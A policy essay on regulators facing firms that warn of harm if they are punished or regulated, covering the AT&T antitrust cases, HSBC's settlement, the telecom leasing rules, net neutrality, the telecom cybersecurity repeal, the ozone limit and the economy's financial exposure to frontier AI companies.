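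A House antitrust subcommittee investigated these contacts and reported on them in 1959. According to Harold Greene, the judge in the second case, the subcommittee found that nobody at the Defense Department had independently checked whether a trial would delay military work (*United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, 1983).

AT&T did better after President Eisenhower took office in 1953. That June its general counsel met the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, at a judicial conference in West Virginia. In a memorandum more than eight months later, the counsel wrote that Brownell thought "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case" and suggested that AT&T could find some practices to give up without really injuring its business. After that delay the account may not be word for word, but it describes the eventual settlement fairly well.

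The Defense Department then asked AT&T to explain why the department should want the case to end. AT&T sent a memorandum that it had written to look like the department's own work. A week later Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent Brownell a letter that was identical to the memorandum except for two minor changes. In it he warned that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

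The warning could still have been right, since AT&T knew better than anyone how it organised its defence work. But the opinion Brownell received was the defendant's, although it looked like a customer's independent view. Treasury officials similarly relied on derivatives dealers in 1998 to judge whether the market would leave the country.

The Justice Department also consulted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated AT&T. An FCC staff lawyer drafted a reply saying that the agency didn't know whether competition would lower Western Electric's prices, and that it could use its powers only as far as its resources allowed. The commissioners deleted both points. AT&T had meanwhile contacted each commissioner individually, and the FCC told the Justice Department that it didn't consider a sale of Western Electric essential.

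### What the 1956 settlement achieved

Under the January 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it agreed to stay out of almost every business except regulated communications and to license its patents to anyone who would pay a reasonable royalty. The judge approved these terms after a hearing whose transcript is six pages long.

Compulsory licensing was the government's main gain, but it is hard to say how much it changed. History of Computer Communications notes that AT&T already licensed its patents freely and had worked to spread its transistor technology. Telephone equipment manufacturers also needed buyers, and the settlement left Western Electric as the Bell companies' in-house supplier. Licences were potentially more useful to firms in other industries, which could use Bell's inventions without selling to AT&T or competing with it.

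The settlement's limit on AT&T's business kept it out of computers. Thomas Kauper, the Justice Department official who filed the second suit, calls the limit "profoundly anticompetitive" in *The AT&T Case* (2009) because it stopped a capable firm from entering new markets. But it also meant that 26 years later the government could offer to lift the limit.

### Rival firms and the suit of 1974

For decades AT&T barred its customers from attaching other companies' devices to its telephones. It even objected to the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece for privacy, arguing that it distorted speech and harmed the person at the other end. The FCC sided with AT&T, but an appeals court disagreed, noting that a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece.

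In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's wider ban on outside equipment. AT&T then insisted that customers use a protective connecting device that it supplied, and competitors complained that it delivered the devices slowly. In 1969 the FCC allowed a small company called MCI to sell private lines between St. Louis and Chicago. MCI could carry calls between the two cities by microwave, but it needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* explains that AT&T's local companies could charge MCI more for a connection than they charged Long Lines, AT&T's long-distance division.

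FCC officials told Kauper privately that AT&T was "unregulatable". The Justice Department sued again in November 1974, seeking to separate Western Electric and the local companies from AT&T. The Watergate scandal had weakened the White House and made the department eager to restore its reputation. Kauper had promised AT&T's lawyers a chance to argue their side before anyone decided whether to sue. They began the meeting by asking Attorney General William Saxbe for his thinking. He answered that he intended to sue, and the department filed the case that afternoon.

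Legal disputes stopped the exchange of evidence for more than thirty months. Greene took over the case in 1978 and made both sides set out their claims in increasingly detailed statements, which narrowed the disagreement to 82 episodes. The trial began in January 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan became president.

### The Defense Department's second attempt

The new defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, asked the Justice Department that February not to accept any break-up that would disrupt the network. He told the Senate that the network was the country's most important communications link for strategic weapons. In April his deputy asked the department to drop the case.

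Defense officials set out their reasons in a paper that June. They argued that in an emergency, somebody has to reroute calls and repair lines across the whole country at once. AT&T could do this because it planned and managed the network from end to end. Separate companies would have less incentive to plan together, and no contract could fully make up for that. They predicted "a lethal long-term effect" on the country's ability to rely on the network.

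This argument was more specific than the one in Wilson's letter. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983) reports that AT&T had again helped to write it. Bolling was an army colonel who largely shared the Defense Department's concerns. AT&T's lawyers then offered the paper as evidence. Greene was annoyed that the department had been dealing with the defendant, but he admitted the paper after a hearing.

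The Commerce Department also wanted to end the case, partly because it thought an intact AT&T would help the United States compete with Japan. A cabinet task force that excluded the Justice Department recommended that Reagan dismiss the case.

### Why the Justice Department continued

The decision fell to William Baxter, a former law professor who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division. He told reporters that he took the Defense Department's concerns seriously but wouldn't "fold up my tent and go away". He had also rejected a milder settlement that was nearly complete when he arrived. Under it, AT&T would have sold three local companies and 40 percent of Western Electric.

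Baxter's main worry was *cross-subsidy*, the use of money from one business to support another. Regulators let a local telephone company charge enough to cover its costs. Suppose AT&T spends $10 million designing a new telephone and records the expense as a cost of local service. Subscribers then pay the $10 million through their bills, and AT&T can undercut an equally efficient manufacturer that has to recover its design costs from sales. Regulators would have to examine AT&T's accounts closely to catch this. If different companies owned the local network and the equipment business, the network's owner would have no reason to charge its subscribers for designing telephones.

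AT&T defended a different cross-subsidy, in which it charged more than cost for long-distance calls to keep local bills low. It warned that competitors would take the profitable long-distance customers and that local bills would then rise. Baxter's plan would end this cross-subsidy too, so his case rested on the belief that competition would be worth the higher local bills.

Luck helped Baxter keep the case against AT&T alive. Attorney General William French Smith had stepped aside because of past ties to the company, and Kauper thinks Smith would probably have dismissed the case. The Federal Judicial Center says instead that Smith backed Baxter because he resented interference from other departments. Either way, only Reagan could easily overrule Baxter, and Reagan's chief of staff, James Baker, worried about how the public would react if he did.

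In September 1981, after hearing the government's evidence, Greene refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the evidence showed the Bell System had broken antitrust law "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time". AT&T still had the chance to rebut this, but the ruling made it much harder for Reagan to drop the case and persuaded AT&T's executives that they would probably lose.

### What had changed since 1956

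The government was at least as dependent on AT&T in 1981 as it had been in 1953. If anything, the Defense Department lobbied harder in 1981, so dependence can't explain why the first suit failed to break up the company and the second succeeded.

Rival firms gave prosecutors witnesses and specific complaints, and MCI brought its own suit against AT&T for damages. Rivals also gave the public a way to check AT&T's technical warnings. By 1979 the FCC had a registration scheme that tested other companies' telephones, so customers could connect them without AT&T's protective device. This showed that the network could work without AT&T controlling every part of it, though it didn't prove that AT&T could safely give up its local companies.

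The Tunney Act of 1974 had also made a quiet settlement harder by requiring a judge to invite comments on an antitrust settlement and then decide whether it is in the public interest. When AT&T and Baxter reached a deal in January 1982, they tried to avoid this review by presenting the deal as a change to the 1956 settlement. A judge in New Jersey approved it within three days. Greene took control of the matter, called their reasoning "disingenuous" and received more than 600 comments.

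Kauper believes that a different attorney general, antitrust chief or chief of staff could have changed the outcome. That seems right about whether the case survived, but it doesn't fully explain why AT&T agreed to break itself up before Greene had reached a verdict.

AT&T had also become more willing to accept a break-up. The local companies were its least profitable major business, and would be worth even less without support from long-distance calls. AT&T most wanted to keep Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and to enter the computer market. In *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture* (Baxter, Brown and colleagues), AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, calls the break-up "the least worst" of his choices. The others included a court defeat, a bill in Congress that kept getting worse for AT&T, and detailed orders about which of its departments could talk to each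 other. Many newspapers reported the deal as a victory for AT&T. The argument about essential service therefore failed partly because AT&T valued keeping those two businesses and entering the computer market more than staying whole.

### Dividing the company without cutting off its customers

AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which held about three quarters of its assets, and kept Long Lines, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The government lifted the 1956 limits on AT&T's business. Greene added several conditions, including one that let the local companies keep the profitable Yellow Pages directories.

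The settlement included several terms meant to keep service running during the breakup. AT&T drew up the plan for its own breakup, subject to approval, and had 18 months to carry it out. It grouped the local companies into seven regional ones and had to give them priority for research, manufacturing and other support until September 1987. The local companies had two years from September 1984 to give all long-distance carriers equal connections. If AT&T and a local company needed the same facility, one could own it and lease part of it to the other.

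The local companies had to set up a single office to coordinate their response to emergencies. The Defense Department complained that the settlement gave this office no money and no clear authority. Greene agreed that the concerns were legitimate and said he would look at them when AT&T submitted its plan.

The division took effect on January 1, 1984, and local bills rose, as AT&T had warned. Brown had predicted increases of 8 to 10 percent a year for four or five years, or 36 to 61 percent in total, and he said in 1989 that this was about what had happened. Long-distance prices fell sharply, as he had also predicted. Customers reported being less satisfied with their service, according to the Federal Judicial Center.

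The Defense Department's warning is harder to judge, because the divided network never went through a nuclear war. By 1989 MCI and another competitor, US Sprint, had laid 43,000 route miles of optical fibre, which gave the military more routes for its messages but also more companies to coordinate.

The break-up didn't end close supervision either. Baxter had hoped the court could withdraw after a clean separation, but Greene spent years ruling on what the regional companies could sell. Baxter said this left the industry with two regulators. One of those companies bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Kauper says this didn't recreate the old monopoly, because the later market had several large competitors. He says he doesn't know whether ordering AT&T to connect rivals and sell some equipment businesses would have been enough without a break-up.

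### HSBC and the threat to its American licence

American prosecutors faced a more immediate danger in 2012, when they considered charging HSBC, a British bank that had refused its government's rescue money in 2008. From at least 2006 to 2009, HSBC's American bank failed to monitor more than $670 billion in transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. Other parts of HSBC had removed the names of customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under sanctions from payment messages so that American banks wouldn't block the payments.

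*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, uses internal Treasury emails to reconstruct the decision. By early September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended seeking a guilty plea. On September 10, George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve and copied the Treasury secretary. He warned that prosecuting such an important bank could spread financial trouble, particularly in Europe and Asia.

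On a call the next day, American bank regulators said that if HSBC pleaded guilty, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's American charter. Losing the charter could cut HSBC off from payments in dollars. British regulators on the call said that even a threat to the charter "could result in a global financial disaster".

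On November 7, Attorney General Eric Holder offered HSBC a *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which prosecutors file charges but suspend them while the firm keeps certain promises. HSBC admitted the facts, agreed to improve its controls over five years and paid about $1.92 billion. It didn't plead guilty, and prosecutors charged none of its staff.

Holder had given HSBC a week to accept or reject the offer, but the talks lasted until December 11 and the bank won changes. Under an early draft, executives who failed on compliance would have lost their whole bonus for the year, but the final version provided only that senior executives could lose it.

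### Was the fear of harming bystanders justified?

Just before the settlement, Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, defended weighing such risks. He said a charge could hurt innocent employees and other companies that dealt with the bank. Holder told the Senate in March 2013 that some banks had become so large that it was difficult to prosecute them. In May, after heavy criticism, he told the House that banks were "not too big to jail" and that the department would bring any case it could prove.

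The committee staff accuse Holder of misleading Congress, because the emails suggest that prosecutors had strong evidence and held back for fear of the consequences. The order of events supports this. But the emails are Treasury officials' accounts of what prosecutors told them, and the Justice Department gave the committee none of its own records, so the evidence can't establish how much weight Holder gave each reason. The staff also worked for Republicans investigating a Democratic administration, and the committee never formally adopted their report.

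Breuer's concern for bystanders was legitimate, but there was little evidence that a prosecution would cause a disaster. When the Justice Department asked the Treasury how a criminal case might affect the financial system, the Treasury said it couldn't offer a meaningful assessment. British officials made the most alarming forecasts, but they also thought the proposed penalties were unfair to their banks. Daniel Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor, complained that the British regulator was being lenient at the industry's request.

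Much of the danger also depended on whether HSBC would keep its charter, which American officials controlled. A guilty plea would have made the Comptroller consider a hearing, but it wouldn't automatically have closed the bank. The regulators could have decided about the charter before any charge and announced their decision together with the decision to charge. The British regulators asked for contingency plans and careful coordination if a guilty plea went ahead. Markets might still have panicked, but the prosecutors would have better understood the risk.

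### Choosing a penalty

An enforcer usually has several ways to act against an essential firm, and they differ a good deal in how much they endanger its service:

| Measure | Danger to the service | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Low, unless it uses up money the firm needs to operate | Shareholders or customers may pay in place of those responsible |
| Outside monitor | Low | The monitor depends on the firm for information and needs someone else to punish it |
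| Order to change conduct | Usually low | Officials may have to supervise details for years |
| Charges against individuals | Low, if others can do their jobs | Prosecutors must prove what each person knew and did |
| Criminal conviction of the firm | High if it could lose its licence | Fear of the consequences may stop anyone from using it |
| Structural separation | Moderate during the change | It is slow, and some firms are hard to divide |

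A record fine can still be small for the firm that pays it. One analyst calculated that HSBC's fine came to about five weeks of its income, and the bank's share price rose on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been relieved that HSBC would keep its American business, but the rise suggests they didn't think the penalty would seriously hurt the bank.

Charging individuals is the most direct answer to the bystander argument. *Too big to fail, too big to jail*, a paper on the HSBC settlement, points out that the risk to the financial system comes from institutions, not their employees. A bank can replace a compliance director within weeks. Manhattan's district attorney said that senior HSBC managers knew of and encouraged the sanctions violations, though prosecutors would still have had to prove a case against a particular person. The final agreement may have made that harder. According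 to Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, it appears, unlike the first draft, to protect employees from prosecution over some prohibited transactions that the bank had already disclosed. An enforcer who settles with a firm to protect its customers does not need to shield its managers from prosecution as well.

Separation suits a firm that already consists of units that can operate on their own. AT&T's local companies had their own territories, executives and state regulators, so AT&T could make them independent without building new businesses from nothing. Kauper thinks such favourable conditions are unlikely to recur. If a firm runs everything through one system, an enforcer may first have to make it separate its records, staff and equipment, which can take longer than the lawsuit.

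## Keeping a rule when markets fall or firms warn about investment

A rule that firms have followed for years can become controversial again when their share prices fall. Officials start to worry about lost jobs and savings, and companies can blame the rule for those losses. In 2002, American telephone companies blamed the requirement that they lease parts of their networks to competitors.

### The duty to lease networks to rivals

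AT&T's break-up in 1984 brought competition to long-distance calls, but most people still had only one local telephone company. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress tried to open up local service. Few newcomers could afford to run a second wire to every home, so the Act made established companies lease them parts of the existing network, such as the line to a customer's house or the switch that routes calls. The FCC's *Triennial Review* page explains that Congress left the agency to decide which parts the established companies had to lease out at prices based on cost.

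A competitor could lease the whole set of parts, known as the *platform*, and sell telephone service without building anything. Supporters hoped newcomers would use leasing to win customers and build their own networks later. Critics doubted that anyone would build a network while leasing was cheap, or that the owner would improve a network its rivals could use at a discount.

Regulators based the price on what an efficient modern network would cost, which could be much less than the owner had spent. SBC, one of the regional companies created by the break-up, complained that a line in its Midwestern territory might cost it $27 to provide, while competitors paid $14. Analysts quoted in Light Reading's *SBC's Fed Up, But So Are Its Critics* (2002) thought SBC's high costs were the problem.

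### How the crash became an argument about leasing

In the late 1990s, internet traffic was doubling about once a year, as FCC chairman Michael Powell told the Senate in *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2002). Many people thought it was doubling every 100 days, and telephone companies borrowed heavily to build networks for that growth. Over two years, traffic would grow nearly 160-fold at the assumed rate, but only fourfold at the real one.

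By July 2002 the telecommunications industry had lost nearly 500,000 American jobs and about $2 trillion in market value in two years. Michael Powell, the FCC chairman, blamed overbuilding, debt, price wars and fraud. One of his six proposed steps towards recovery was to change the rules on network access so that companies would invest more. That might have been good policy, but he hadn't named network leasing as a cause of the crash. Competitive carriers were already angry with him for suggesting that the industry had too many companies, according to Light Reading's *Powell Peeves Competitive Carriers* (2002).

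Powell's share-price figures also suggest that leasing was not the main cause. Established local companies, which had to lease out their networks, had lost 40 percent of their value since January, while long-distance companies had lost 68 percent and wireless companies 71 percent. The local companies might still have lost less without the leasing duty.

Telephones kept working despite shareholders' losses. Since November 2001, 23 companies that provided wired or fixed wireless service had gone bankrupt, but Powell said that customers had suffered only the most minor disruptions.

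That September, SBC announced 11,000 job cuts, after 10,000 earlier that year. It also cut its capital budget from $8 billion in 2002 to between $5 billion and $6 billion in 2003. SBC blamed the poor economy and regulation, and said leasing prices had caused it to lose nearly 3 million lines that year. One independent analyst replied that many customers had switched to mobile phones, or had dropped a second line because they no longer needed it for the internet.

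### What the 2003 review and the courts removed

The FCC finished a review of the leasing rules in February 2003 but took another six months to publish the text because its members were so divided, according to the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering (2003). A majority led by Kevin Martin outvoted Powell, kept the platform available for many customers and left the detailed decisions to state regulators. However, the FCC (2003) ended the leasing of switches for business customers with high-capacity lines, unless a state could show a need for it. It also exempted new broadband networks from leasing at regulated prices. In her separate statement, Commissioner Kathleen Q. Abernathy (2003) expected this exemption to restore the incentive to build with fibre.

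In March 2004 a federal appeals court struck down key parts of the rules in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), objecting to how the FCC had handed decisions to the states. The Bush administration chose not to appeal, saying that clear national rules would promote competition and investment. Spiwak (2004) complained about this in *A Little Intellectual Honesty Please…*. That December the FCC ended the duty to lease out the platform, after a one-year transition. The same court upheld a set of leasing rules in 2006, ten years after the Act, and noted that the FCC had failed three times before (D.C. Circuit, 2006).

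The network owners therefore won in court on legal grounds, and the judges didn't have to decide whether leasing had reduced investment. The regulator's repeated defeats also gave the owners a fair complaint that it is hard to plan a network for the next twenty years when nobody knows which parts competitors will be able to lease.

### What happened to investment and competition

SBC's spending plans changed along with the rules:

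| Date | Leasing rules | SBC's plans |
|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | Competitors can lease the platform | Cut yearly investment by $2–3 billion |
| 2003 | FCC exempts new broadband networks but keeps much of the platform | Invest $5–6 billion in total |
| June 2004 | Court has struck down key rules | Spend $4–6 billion on fibre over five years |
| October 2004 | FCC grants more relief for broadband | Build faster and reach 18 million homes by the end of 2007 |
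| December 2004 | FCC phases out the platform | |

Lightwave's *SBC accelerates network deployment in wake of FCC broadband rulings* reports that SBC credited the FCC when it sped up its network deployment. Verizon, another regional company, was also building fibre and planned to hire thousands of people. The exemption for new networks probably encouraged this building, because a company wants to know whether it will have to share the fibre it builds.

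The case for abolishing the platform is weaker. In 2004, months before the FCC phased out the platform, Light Reading's *SBC's $6 Billion Banquet* reported that the industry's capital spending was set to rise for the first time since 2000. SBC's original fibre plan came to about $1 billion a year, less than half the cut SBC had announced in 2002. *What Did the Unbundled Network Element Platform Cost?*, a later scholarly article, describes the debate about leasing and investment as largely inconclusive.

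Competition from companies that leased the platform declined. A critic quoted in Converge Digest's *FCC Adopts New Network Unbundling Rules* pointed out that the largest long-distance companies had already given up selling to households, and predicted that others would follow. SBC, a regional company, bought AT&T in 2005, and Verizon bought MCI soon afterwards, so two of the biggest potential competitors became part of the companies they had leased from. Cable and mobile companies, which used their own networks, still competed with SBC and Verizon.

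### Net neutrality and the choice of baseline

Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat traffic equally, without slowing some websites or selling faster delivery to others. The FCC adopted them in 2015 by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service, the same legal category as telephone calls. The agency reversed this in 2018 under President Trump and restored the rules in April 2024 under President Biden, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*. An appeals court suspended the rules in August 2024.

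On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules. It held that broadband providers offer only an "information service", so the FCC had no authority to impose the rules (Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025)). Courts had previously accepted the FCC's changes of position, but in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. State net neutrality laws remain in force.

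During the first repeal, both sides relied on investment studies that seemed to contradict each other. Free Press, a group that campaigned for the rules, found in 2017 that listed internet providers had invested about 5 percent more in the two years after the 2015 vote than in the two years before. The economist Hal Singer found that investment by twelve large providers fell about 5.6 percent between 2014 and 2016. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank, estimated that the mere threat of the new classification had made the industry's investment 20 to 30 percent lower each year from 2011 to 2015 than it would otherwise have been.

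Free Press and Singer disagreed partly because they counted different spending. Singer left out AT&T's investment in Mexico and in the satellite broadcaster DirecTV, and phones Sprint leased to customers. Those exclusions make sense, because none of this spending builds American broadband networks. But his comparison can't show that net neutrality caused the fall in investment. AT&T had announced before the vote that it would spend less in 2015 because it was finishing a large upgrade.

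Ford instead compared actual investment with an estimate of what the industry would have invested without the threat, based on other industries whose investment had previously followed a similar path. Suppose a company invested $10 billion before a rule and $10.2 billion after it, but would have invested $11 billion without it. Its investment rose by 2 percent but was 7 percent lower than it would have been. This is the right comparison for judging a rule, but Ford's result depends heavily on the industries he chose and on measuring the effect from 2010, when the FCC first discussed the change. It is hard to believe that a rule that didn't yet exist reduced investment by a fifth or more without some sign of this in the companies' plans.

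The repeal's effect on investment is also hard to isolate. The repeal took effect in the same year as a tax law that gave companies another reason to invest by letting them deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately.

### Telephone security after the Chinese hacks

Firms can also get rid of a rule without warning that it will reduce investment. In 2024, the public learned that Chinese state-backed hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least eight US communications companies. The hackers obtained records of who had called whom and sometimes intercepted calls and texts.

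Five days before President Biden left office, the FCC responded with a ruling in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) that a 1994 wiretap law already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. Carriers would probably break that law if they didn't take basic precautions, such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws. The agency also proposed that companies certify every year that they had a security plan and were following it.

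Three trade associations asked the FCC's new leadership to rescind the ruling. Their lawyers argued in an October letter that the ruling would undermine carriers' voluntary cooperation with the government, according to Federal News Network's *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack* (2025). The carriers had reportedly repaired vulnerable equipment faster, tightened access to their systems and shared more information about threats. On November 20, 2025, the FCC voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposed rules.

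The FCC majority's order raised serious legal objections to the ruling. The 1994 law refers to interception within a carrier's "switching premises", but the ruling covered whole networks. The agency had also skipped public comment, and the majority believed the agency could enforce the law only through formal rules. But the majority also dropped the proposed rules, which would have gone through public comment. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, had offered to rework them with her colleagues, who declined.

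The majority was less convincing on practical grounds. It called the ruling vague, warned of "costly new burdens", and said that identical requirements for every carrier wouldn't stop a sophisticated foreign attack. But it acknowledged in its own order that the hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which basic precautions are meant to fix. Voluntary measures may also have fixed many of these weaknesses, but Gomez objected that without a standard, nobody could tell which carriers had acted.

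The carriers had influence mainly because the government needed their help. Officials depend on carriers to report intrusions, much as bank regulators depend on banks for information. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said intelligence officials had told him that regulating then would discourage cooperation.

Since then, the FCC has required one narrower group, the companies that distribute emergency alerts, to use strong passwords, install security updates promptly and run firewalls (SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026)). In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to create voluntary standards for telephone networks in general, with optional certification by an outside assessor. Warner had criticised the repeal and warned that voluntary codes without penalties wouldn't stop the hackers, according to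 The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

### The ozone limit that President Obama withdrew

Ozone near the ground is the main ingredient of smog and makes lung disease worse. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a limit of 75 parts per billion, although its scientific advisers had recommended between 60 and 70. It later proposed a limit in that range, and in July 2011 it sent the White House a final draft that set the limit at 70.

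Businesses said many companies would find it virtually impossible to comply with the EPA's draft ozone standard, especially in a slow economy (Taft's *President Withdraws New Ozone Standard*). Republicans in Congress treated the rule as a test of whether Obama cared about jobs, and an election was approaching. On September 2, the day the government reported no job growth for August, Obama asked the EPA to withdraw the draft. He cited the economic recovery and said states shouldn't have to start work on a limit that the EPA would reconsider in 2013.

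The law forbids the EPA to consider costs when it sets this limit, as Holleb Hotaling (2011), in *President Obama Withdraws Support of New Ozone Air Quality Standards*, points out. It still has to estimate them:

| When the EPA made the estimate | Limit (parts per billion) | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 60 | $52–90 billion | $35–100 billion |
| 2010 | 70 | $19–25 billion | $13–37 billion |
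| 2015 (excluding California) | 70 | $1.4 billion | $2.9–5.9 billion |

Most of the benefits are the value of avoiding early deaths. News reports of the withdrawal said the new limit would have prevented 12,000 deaths a year, but that was the highest estimate for a limit of 60.

In October 2015 the EPA set the limit at 70, the same as in the draft that Obama had withdrawn. So the withdrawal delayed the limit by four years but didn't permanently weaken it. The cost estimate had fallen by more than 90 percent, mainly because the EPA now expected other rules to bring ozone down in most of the country. The 2015 estimate leaves out the cost of those other rules, so the drop doesn't prove that businesses had exaggerated in 2011.

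Obama's point about doing the work twice was reasonable, although the new limit came two years later than he had suggested. The argument about the weak recovery was less reasonable. States usually get years to meet a new ozone limit, so much of the spending would have come after the slump, though new factories would have faced stricter permits straight away. The administration also adopted other air pollution rules despite the weak economy. The Associated Press' *Obama yields on smog rule in face of GOP demands* (2011) mentions stricter fuel standards for cars and the first national limit on mercury from power plants, both of which Republicans and industry opposed.

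### How to test an investment warning

An official who receives a warning like SBC's can check it in five steps:

1. **Compare what the firm tells different audiences.** SBC's announcement of job cuts emphasised regulation. Its later outlook for 2003, reported by Converge Digest (2003), attributed the smaller capital budget to "weak demand" as well as leasing prices. Companies can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so what they tell investors is usually better evidence.
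2. **Ask for the baseline.** The firm should show what it would invest without the rule if demand and interest rates stayed the same. SBC's $8 billion budget for 2002 was a poor baseline for 2003, because spending was falling across the industry. Similar firms that don't have to follow the rule are a better comparison.
3. **Check the dates.** SBC had earlier blamed regulation for cutting back a broadband project. But analysts told eWeek that the rules had barely changed since 1998, when SBC was enthusiastic about broadband, and that work on the project seemed to have slowed months before the announcement.
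4. **Count other firms' investment.** A rule that makes an established company build less may let its competitors build more. It may also discourage them from building at all, as critics of leasing feared, so the official needs figures for the whole industry.
5. **Follow the money after relief.** The firm should say in advance what it will build, where and by when. New spending counts in favour of the warning only if it exceeds what the firm had already planned and what similar firms spend without relief.

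A warning can pass all five checks and still not justify repeal. If the EPA's estimates were right, a stricter ozone limit would have saved lives and cost businesses billions of dollars, and someone had to decide whether saving those lives was worth the money.

When a firm's warning about investment looks sound, officials can limit relief to the investment at risk. The FCC did this in 2003 when it exempted new broadband networks but let competitors keep leasing much of the old telephone network. It could also have made the exemption expire in any area where a company hadn't built the new network by an agreed date.

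## Measuring how far the economy depends on frontier AI firms

In 2002 the telephone company that complained about the leasing rule was also the one cutting its investment. In AI, a rule may cover one company while others do most of the spending. A rule on frontier models would apply to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but most of the money that worries officials belongs to chipmakers, above all Nvidia, to cloud companies that build data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and to their investors and lenders. Alphabet and Meta run data centres and also develop their own models.

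### Output and investment

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026). Doubling that gives about $33 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of 1 percent of an American economy of more than $30 trillion. The company's contribution to output is smaller, because output excludes payments to suppliers. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) puts the whole AI industry's share at 3.6 percent. Most of that is probably spending on buildings and equipment, since the same article puts the industry's investment for 2026 at almost $1 trillion.

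Cloud companies do most of this investing. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report, says that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. In Senate testimony, West (2026) cited a forecast that large technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. They would have to raise much of the rest from lenders and investors.

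AI's share of economic growth is easy to misread because much AI equipment is imported. When a company imports a $100 server, investment rises by $100, but statisticians also subtract $100 of imports, so the purchase adds nothing to output. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), business investment added a little over 2 percentage points to that figure, and trade subtracted 3.2.

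Imported AI equipment is subtracted from GDP as an import but also added as investment, so an estimate of AI's effect on growth has to include both. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) attribute to AI equipment about 1.5 points of what imports subtracted from US growth in the third quarter. The newspaper's conclusion that AI was holding growth back goes too far because it leaves out the investment. Counting the investment without the imports would overstate AI's contribution. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the contribution of AI investment to growth in 2025 at just 0.4 percent.

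AI may also support growth indirectly. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* notes that consumer spending was rising much faster than wages, and suggests that wealthier households were spending gains from their shares. If so, a fall in AI share prices would reduce consumption even if every data centre kept running.

### Shares and pension savings

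In October 2026 Nvidia made up 8 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies that many retirement funds follow. Someone with $10,000 in such a fund had about $800 in Nvidia. If Nvidia's shares fell 12 percent, as they did on one day that November, this saver would lose about $96.

Nvidia's total losses that month were much larger. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his personal conduct, and the company lost $1.5 trillion in market value within two weeks. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) estimates that this cost American households $1.2 trillion, or about $9,200 each. The estimate extends a rough assumption by the economist Justin Wolfers and implies that American households bear four fifths of the loss. The $9,200 figure is an average, so it hides the difference between families with large portfolios and those with none.

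President Trump then pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, and the company regained nearly $1 trillion in market value in a day. Robert Reich, a former labor secretary, said that Huang and Nvidia had "officially been deemed too big to fail". Market exposure probably influenced Trump, but he was also a friend of Huang's and owned Nvidia shares, so we can't tell from this episode how much the exposure mattered.

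Savers' direct exposure to frontier developers is newer. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, and they had lost more than 20 percent by the next day, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, citing a European Central Bank (ECB) review, reports that American technology and AI companies make up 16 to 26 percent of the shares held by non-bank financial firms in Europe. That range includes companies with large businesses outside AI, so it overstates the financial firms' exposure to a rule on frontier models.

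### Debt and private credit

Cloud companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of their earnings, and many now borrow. In its November 2026 stability report, the Federal Reserve counted $680 billion of debt issued for data centres and other advanced computing by October, five times the total for 2023. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, adds that this was nearly a third of all new investment-grade debt from companies outside finance (debt that rating agencies consider fairly safe). Three years earlier the share was under 6 percent.

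Debt that appears in the companies' accounts is only part of what they have promised. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) gives the Fed's figures for seven large technology companies in mid-2026:

| Obligation | Amount | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Debt on the balance sheet | Under $1 trillion | Money they have already borrowed |
| Guarantees and contract commitments | Over $2 trillion | Promises to buy things such as electricity, or to cover someone else's loss |
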